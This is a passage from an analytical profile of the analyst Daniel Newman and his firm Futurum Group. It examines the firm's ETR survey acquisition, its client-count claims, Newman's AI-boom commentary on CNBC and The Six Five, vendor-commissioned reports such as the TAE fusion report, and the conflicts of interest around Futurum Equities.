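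In this basic form, the score measures how many customers are raising or cutting their spending, but not by how much. A customer that plans to spend 6% more counts the same as one that plans to double its budget. A small vendor can also outscore a much larger one, so analysts writing for SiliconANGLE (2021) plotted Net Score against how widespread each vendor was in the survey.

Futurum Group (2026) says ETR's community has nearly 10,000 technology leaders with more than $2 trillion in spending power. Each survey round reaches only some of them. According to RWS Magazine, one round in 2022 had 1,200 respondents, with top executives making up 33% and vice-presidents or directors 45%.

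Hedge funds, private equity firms and other investors pay for the data because ETR asks technology buyers what they plan to spend, while vendors report sales only after the money is spent. The survey also covers private companies, which seldom publish results. ETR has more than 15 years of answers on over 400 vendors, so investors can compare a vendor's new score with its earlier ones and check how well those predicted its sales.

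Newman credits ETR with detecting changes in demand for the security company CrowdStrike and the data company Snowflake months before those changes appeared in published results. He chose these examples himself, and judging the survey's reliability would also require knowing how often it gave false alarms or missed changes.

Newman explained the purchase to Shimel, who disclosed in *Where Opinion Meets Proof* (2026) that Futurum owns Shimel's company. Newman said he could have licensed data more easily, but many AI research tools draw on the same public information, and he wanted a source that competitors could not copy. This is a sensible reason to own ETR, but the survey now belongs to a company with many clients among the vendors the survey measures, and investors will want to know that those clients cannot influence the results.

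### Futurum Forward

In July 2026 Newman combined these products into Futurum Forward. According to Futurum Group's *AI Decision Intelligence* (2026), it includes the Intelligence Platform, ETR, a service for vendors' analyst relations staff, and a service that produces personalised research and estimates how much a product will earn or save its buyer. AI agents gather and summarise information, which a "Forward Analyst" uses to advise buyers, vendors and investors.

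In *AI Decision Intelligence*, Newman criticises older firms for collecting "a toll at every stop", because buyers, vendors and investors all pay for the same report. But he plans to produce an insight once and sell it to the same three groups. Forward may well be faster than a quarterly report, but it would not remove the conflict of interest in serving all three.

Under the safeguards Newman proposes, Futurum would check every report against its full client list, disclose any relationships in the text and have a second checker look for errors. These disclosures would tell readers much more than the general one in his earlier VentureBeat articles. Newman admits that parts of Forward are not yet working, but says the safeguards are.

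### Size and standing

Futurum is privately owned and does not publish its revenue. Newman told ARInsights around May 2023 that it had grown to nearly 100 people. In later announcements, the firm gives its number of clients instead of staff.

| Date | Clients claimed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about May 2023 | well over 200 | ARInsights |
| December 2023 | more than 260 | Futurum Group |
| April 2024 | over 600, including Techstrong's | Futurum Group |
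| January 2025 | more than 260 | Futurum Group |
| August 2025 | more than 515 | Futurum Group |
| June 2026 | more than 200 in the Fortune 500 | Futurum Group |

These figures do not show steady growth. The January 2025 number probably repeats an old company description and leaves out Techstrong. The 2026 figure counts only clients among the 500 largest American companies by revenue. The same web page calls them clients, "relationships" and users of the Intelligence Platform, though a company could fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

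In May 2023 Futurum called itself the "world's largest independent tech analyst and research firm", in a market worth $9.4 billion. Gartner had about 20,000 employees at the time, so the claim depends on an unusual meaning of "independent". Two years later Futurum promised to disrupt a $90 billion industry, so it must have been defining the market much more broadly.

The trade press provides little independent evidence for checking these claims. *Futurum Buy 'Bridges Wall Street and Silicon Valley'* (Thomas, 2026), for example, mostly repeats what the two companies said about the ETR deal. ARInsights ranks Futurum's analysts highly in its Power 100, a list of influential industry analysts. The ranking supports Newman's claim to influence, but it does not measure the firm's size or the quality of its research.

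### Newman's 2023 forecast

In the ARInsights interview, Newman predicted that generative AI would bring "a major pivot" in the analyst industry within 12 to 24 months, or by about May 2025. His July 2026 essay suggests that this had not happened, since he writes that the older firms "have not noticed" the threat. That is unfair to IDC at least, a long-established competitor that by June 2026 had announced an AI platform called Quanta and had a new chief executive (IDC, 2026). The industry was changing, but more slowly than Newman had forecast.

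He also expected his own firm to have "a different model for making money" within two or three years, or by about May 2026. By then Futurum had added the AI-based platform and Signal, and it gained ETR's investor clients in June. But it was still selling advice, product tests and media services and producing reports with vendors, including one with Google Cloud in September 2026 that is listed on Newman's author page at Futurum. In his essay, Newman tells vendors that they remain "the core client this platform was built with and for". Without a revenue breakdown, it is impossible to tell how much the newer products earn.

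## Newman as a television and market commentator on the AI boom

Newman spoke to investors on television for years before he bought ETR. He comments on CNBC and Bloomberg, mostly about chip companies and their results, and discusses the week's technology and market news with Moorhead on The Six Five. He argues that demand for AI is real, will last and exceeds what the industry can supply. Several companies that profit from that demand also produce research with his firm.

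### Television appearances and the analyst ranking

Newman seems to be a guest on CNBC rather than the holder of a paid post there. His company biography at Futurum calls him a contributor to Forbes and MarketWatch but mentions CNBC only for television appearances. According to Futurum's list of broadcasts, he joined CNBC's *Power Lunch* to discuss Nvidia's results and Apple's new products. In another interview he said that buying Intel would not be the best path for Qualcomm, a rival chipmaker rumoured to be considering a bid. His colleagues also appear on CNBC. Olivier Blanchard, for example, previewed Nvidia's results on *Squawk Box*.

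Newman has also explained Nvidia's results on other channels. Moomoo's *Breaking Down Nvidia's Q2 Results and Forecast* contains a clip of him on *Bloomberg The Close* after Nvidia forecast quarterly revenue of about $32.5 billion, which was above the average estimate of $31.9 billion but well below the highest, $37.9 billion. *Futurum Group CEO Daniel Newman Gives Takeaways from Nvidia’s Q1 Earnings* (2026) is a seven-minute interview on the NYSE's own channel.

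Newman's biography on the speakers' site eSpeakers places him in the top five of more than 8,000 analysts, according to ARInsights, with several spells at number one. ARInsights ranks analysts by influence, not by the quality of their research. The biography gives no dates for these positions and does not explain how ARInsights calculates them.

### The case against a bubble

At CES, the January technology show in Las Vegas, Newman said that people who call AI a bubble "really don't understand what's happening" (Mishra, 2026, *Real AI Crisis Is Compute Shortage, Not Bubble, Says Daniel Newman*). He argued that the real problem is a shortage of compute, the processing capacity that AI needs. He said that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as generate text, would need far more of it. Electricity was also short, he said: "We don't have enough turbines." He expected demand to build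 up over the next five to ten years.

He also argued that AI had hardly touched the most valuable data, which companies keep in their own systems for work such as drug discovery and manufacturing. To show that AI was already in use, he said that Google's Gemini was generating 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). He also said that AI had cut some market research at his own firm from six months to two weeks. This example also promotes Futurum, which sells AI-assisted research.

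By early May Newman had sharpened the argument to "models are not the moat. Compute is the moat", according to his and Moorhead's episode notes. A moat is an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. OpenAI had just ended Microsoft's exclusive right to offer its models through the cloud, and the models went on sale through Amazon the next day. Newman reasoned that OpenAI needed more compute than any one cloud company could supply, and that every cloud company needed to offer all the leading models.

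There was good evidence of a shortage of compute. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said he had turned down two customers who each wanted to buy all the capacity of Graviton, Amazon's own processor. But models may also confer an advantage. Google and Amazon were putting tens of billions of dollars into Anthropic, which makes models, and would have had little reason to if all models were equally good. An advantage in compute would not necessarily belong to Nvidia either, because the largest cloud companies were buying chips from several suppliers and designing their own.

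In the same episode, Newman said that every estimate of the AI market up to 2030 was too low because nobody had "the gall" to estimate exponential growth. The notes don't include an estimate of his own.

### The case for caution

A shortage of compute does not rule out a bubble, because buyers can compete for chips and still lose money if the chips never earn back their cost. Newman's evidence shows that demand is high today, but the bubble debate is about whether later income will justify the spending.

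Moorhead made this point in early May in "The Flip", the podcast's staged debate. He said cloud companies were spending about $700 billion so that Anthropic and OpenAI could bring in $100 billion of revenue, which was "not yet a clean return story". Microsoft's shares had fallen 12% since January even though its results had beaten expectations, and shares in ServiceNow, a business software company, had dropped 14% after good results. Newman, arguing the other side, pointed to annual growth of 63% at Google Cloud, 40% at Microsoft's Azure and 28% at Amazon's cloud business, and to Google Cloud's $460 billion of unfilled orders. He also said that only 20% of companies and 2% of consumers were using AI, though the second number must refer to something narrower than use, such as paid subscriptions. Both hosts admitted that they agreed more than they had let on.

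Moorhead's comparison is somewhat unfair to the cloud companies, because data centres last for years and serve many customers besides two AI labs. But Newman's growth figures measure sales, not the return on the money spent, and some of those sales depend on the cloud companies' own investments. In April, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud in return. The podcast's summary mistakenly described the $100 billion as Amazon's commitment to Anthropic.

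Prices are another weak point, and on this the hosts were giving their own views rather than playing assigned parts. Both thought that when AI companies stopped subsidising tokens and customers had to pay the full cost of running agents, customers might turn to smaller or open models, which would reduce what the leading labs could charge. Better software could also ease the shortage. A Google method for compressing the memory that models use had unsettled chip shares in March, because investors could not tell whether it would reduce demand for chips or make AI cheap enough to increase it.

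By 2 November, the notes to The Six Five (2026) described capital, more than demand, as determining which companies could expand. Five days later, they cited results from AMD, Arm and other chip companies as evidence that demand had not slowed. The notes present both hosts' views, but the point about capital adds to Newman's argument in January, when he talked about turbines and chips but not about who would pay for them.

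### Two forecasts

In Futurum Group's *NVIDIA GTC*, Newman took what he called a "victory lap" for a forecast he had made on *Squawk Box* in August 2022. By his account, Nvidia's shares had fallen to $130 when he said that AI would give the company a huge year. The price had doubled by the time he told the story. Nvidia's market value briefly passed $5 trillion in the spring of 2026, so he was right about the direction, and he made the forecast before ChatGPT made the idea popular. But he chose this example himself, and one correct forecast is not enough to judge his overall record.

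His January 2026 forecast, "2026 we will see significant AI ROI" (return on investment), is a fairer test because he published it in advance. He meant returns for companies that use AI as well as for those that sell it. The forecast looks right for large vendors. Cloud sales grew, and by April ServiceNow was earning from AI at a rate of $1.5 billion a year, 50% above its earlier target. The forecast looks unproven for their customers, because these sales don't show whether customers got their money back. In September Futurum was still publishing advice on how companies could track what their AI use cost them.

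Revell (2026), in *Colette Kress named Nvidia interim CEO*, reported on 12 November 2026 that Jensen Huang had abruptly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, a week before quarterly results. Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive. It is unclear what Newman thinks of the change.

### AI safety and regulation

Few published views on AI safety can be clearly attributed to Newman. The Six Five has discussed the subject several times in 2026, including in coverage of Anthropic's decision to limit access to its Mythos model (11 April) and of hearings in New York on the AI labs' accountability (12 October), but the episode notes do not separate his opinions from Moorhead's. On 20 April the two debated whether governments should regulate AI as a public utility. The notes do not identify who argued which side, and either man may have argued for a position he does not hold.

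He has been clearer on Chinese models, predicting in May that serious American companies would not build products on them at scale and that the models would spread mainly in countries less worried about where their data goes. His most detailed proposals on government policy concern electricity. They appear in a report his firm produced about a fusion company, working with that company's merger partner.

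### Research produced with vendors

The list of publications under Newman (2026) includes four commissioned reports from a period of nine months, each labelled "in partnership with" a company.

| Date | Subject | Partner | Partner's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | TAE Technologies and fusion power | Trump Media | was merging with TAE |
| 24 March 2026 | getting a return from AI in everyday use | Nebius | sells the service named in the title |
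| 4 May 2026 | AI as five layers of infrastructure | Nvidia | sells AI chips |
| 9 September 2026 | the cost of tokens | Google Cloud | sells computing and AI models |

The Nvidia brief, *Five Layers of the AI Cake*, is addressed partly to policymakers and investors. It came out within about a week of the episode in which Newman called all market estimates too low and discussed Nvidia's $5 trillion valuation. His NYSE interview on Nvidia's results probably followed later that month, since the company's first quarter ends in late April. Nvidia's name appears on the brief, but television viewers learn of the connection only if Newman or the presenter mentions it.

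This does not show that Nvidia bought his opinion. He was already optimistic about the company in 2022, and he has largely been right since then. But an analyst with such clients has less reason to look for evidence against them, and viewers cannot tell whether Newman has done so.

The firm presents the work as impartial. Its sales pitch promises clients "objectivity and credibility" and research that "moves decisions and markets". In July 2026, Newman proposed naming client relationships in the text of each report, which would help readers but would not cover what he says on air. The podcast carries a disclaimer that nothing in it is investment advice and that the hosts "are not investment advisors", but the disclaimer does not identify the hosts' clients.

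### The TAE report

The clearest conflict of interest involved TAE Technologies, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. On 18 December 2025 it agreed to merge with Trump Media, which runs Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal valued the combined company at $6 billion including debt, with each side's shareholders owning about half. Trump Media would invest up to $200 million in TAE at once and another $100 million before the merger closed, which the companies expected in mid-2026.

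Futurum Group announced its report on the same day. Newman had led a team that examined TAE's technology before the deal, and he said that they had spent "the past few weeks advising" on the merger. They came away "absolutely blown away". He wrote the report with Erik Bethke, Futurum's technology chief, and they reasoned as follows:

1. AI could add 130 gigawatts to American electricity demand by 2030, or 12% of the peak load.
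2. Existing nuclear plants and renewable sources have struggled to supply that much reliable power at an acceptable cost.
3. TAE has heated plasma, the electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place, to more than 75 million °C, and its design uses parts that ordinary suppliers can provide.
4. If its preferred fuel fails, TAE can fall back on tritium, a form of hydrogen, so investors have a "parachute".

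From this, Newman and Bethke concluded that regulators should prepare simpler permits for fusion plants and that investing in TAE offered a large potential gain with limited risk. The report's web page, Futurum Group's *TAE Technologies*, goes further and calls TAE the "safest" bet of its kind in advanced energy and its programme "validated" and "conservatively managed".

The evidence does not support that much confidence. High temperature is necessary for fusion, but a power plant must also produce more energy than it consumes, at a price customers will pay. A second fuel protects investors only if the reactor works with it. TAE's plant also could not help with the power shortage in 2030, because the company aimed to generate its first electricity in late 2031. Futurum was slightly more cautious and considered commercial use plausible in the early to mid-2030s.

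Futurum disclosed its advisory work in the announcement, and the report carries the partnership label. But by the day the deal became public, the firm had advised on the merger, produced a report with one of the parties and then recommended the other to investors. Disclosure gives readers a reason to be careful with such a report, but it cannot make the firm independent. Three weeks later, at CES, Newman warned about the shortage of turbines.

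The merger has taken longer than planned. US regulators cleared the share registration on 5 November 2026, and Trump Media's shareholders will vote on 14 December (Trump Media, 2026). The companies hope to complete the deal by the end of the year. In the same announcement, Trump Media warns that TAE may be unable to build a viable reactor on schedule "or at all". Companies routinely include such warnings, but this one still describes a much riskier prospect than "safest" suggests.

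In Trump Media's *Sara Fischer and Kevin McGurn Interview Transcript* (2026), the Axios reporter Fischer said in October that TAE had raised doubt about its ability to keep going, and asked whether Trump Media's shareholders were bailing it out. McGurn, Trump Media's interim chief executive, replied, "I actually think it's the opposite," and pointed to his company's cash and bitcoin. His answer explains how the merged company could fund TAE but does little to rebut the suggestion that TAE needs the money.

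### Futurum Equities

Newman's firm entered equity analysis directly in mid-2025, when it launched Futurum Equities under Shay Boloor, an investor with a large following on X. According to Futurum Group, the unit would also distribute its daily market notes with Stocktwits, an online community for investors. In August it added stock picks for individual investors. It called this a "sell-side" service, a term that normally refers to research by banks and brokers.

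In February 2026, Futurum Equities (2026) appointed Rolf Bulk, who had been a financial analyst for more than a decade, to lead its research on chips and infrastructure. The unit now judges shares in an industry that includes some of Futurum's most important clients. A favourable note could please a client, and an unfavourable one could cost the firm business. Futurum's industry analysts may also hear about a vendor's plans before shareholders do.

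Futurum said in August 2025 that its equity work was "strictly separated" from its advisory practice, and Futurum Group promised "full independence" and clear disclosures with all comments on particular shares. Boloor has criticised other research as "noisy or conflicted" and said his own would be neither.

Newman's roles make the separation harder to believe. He runs the whole group, so Boloor's analysts share a chief executive with the people who sell advice to vendors, though they may still reach their own conclusions. His 2025 biography for the Milken Institute, a think tank, presents him as an adviser to chief executives, boards and institutional investors. He also appears on the Futurum Equities podcast, where he and Boloor discussed investment themes and previewed what they were building together in *Ep. 28 + Special Announcement*. The appointment of Bulk came with a promise to combine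 the group's existing methods with those of sell-side research.

The older assurance in Newman's VentureBeat author note, that Futurum Research held no shares in companies it cited, does not settle the matter either. It covers the firm's holdings but not its staff's, and dates from before the firm began picking stocks. To judge the separation, investors would need to know who can see clients' confidential information, who sets the equity analysts' pay and which shares the analysts own.
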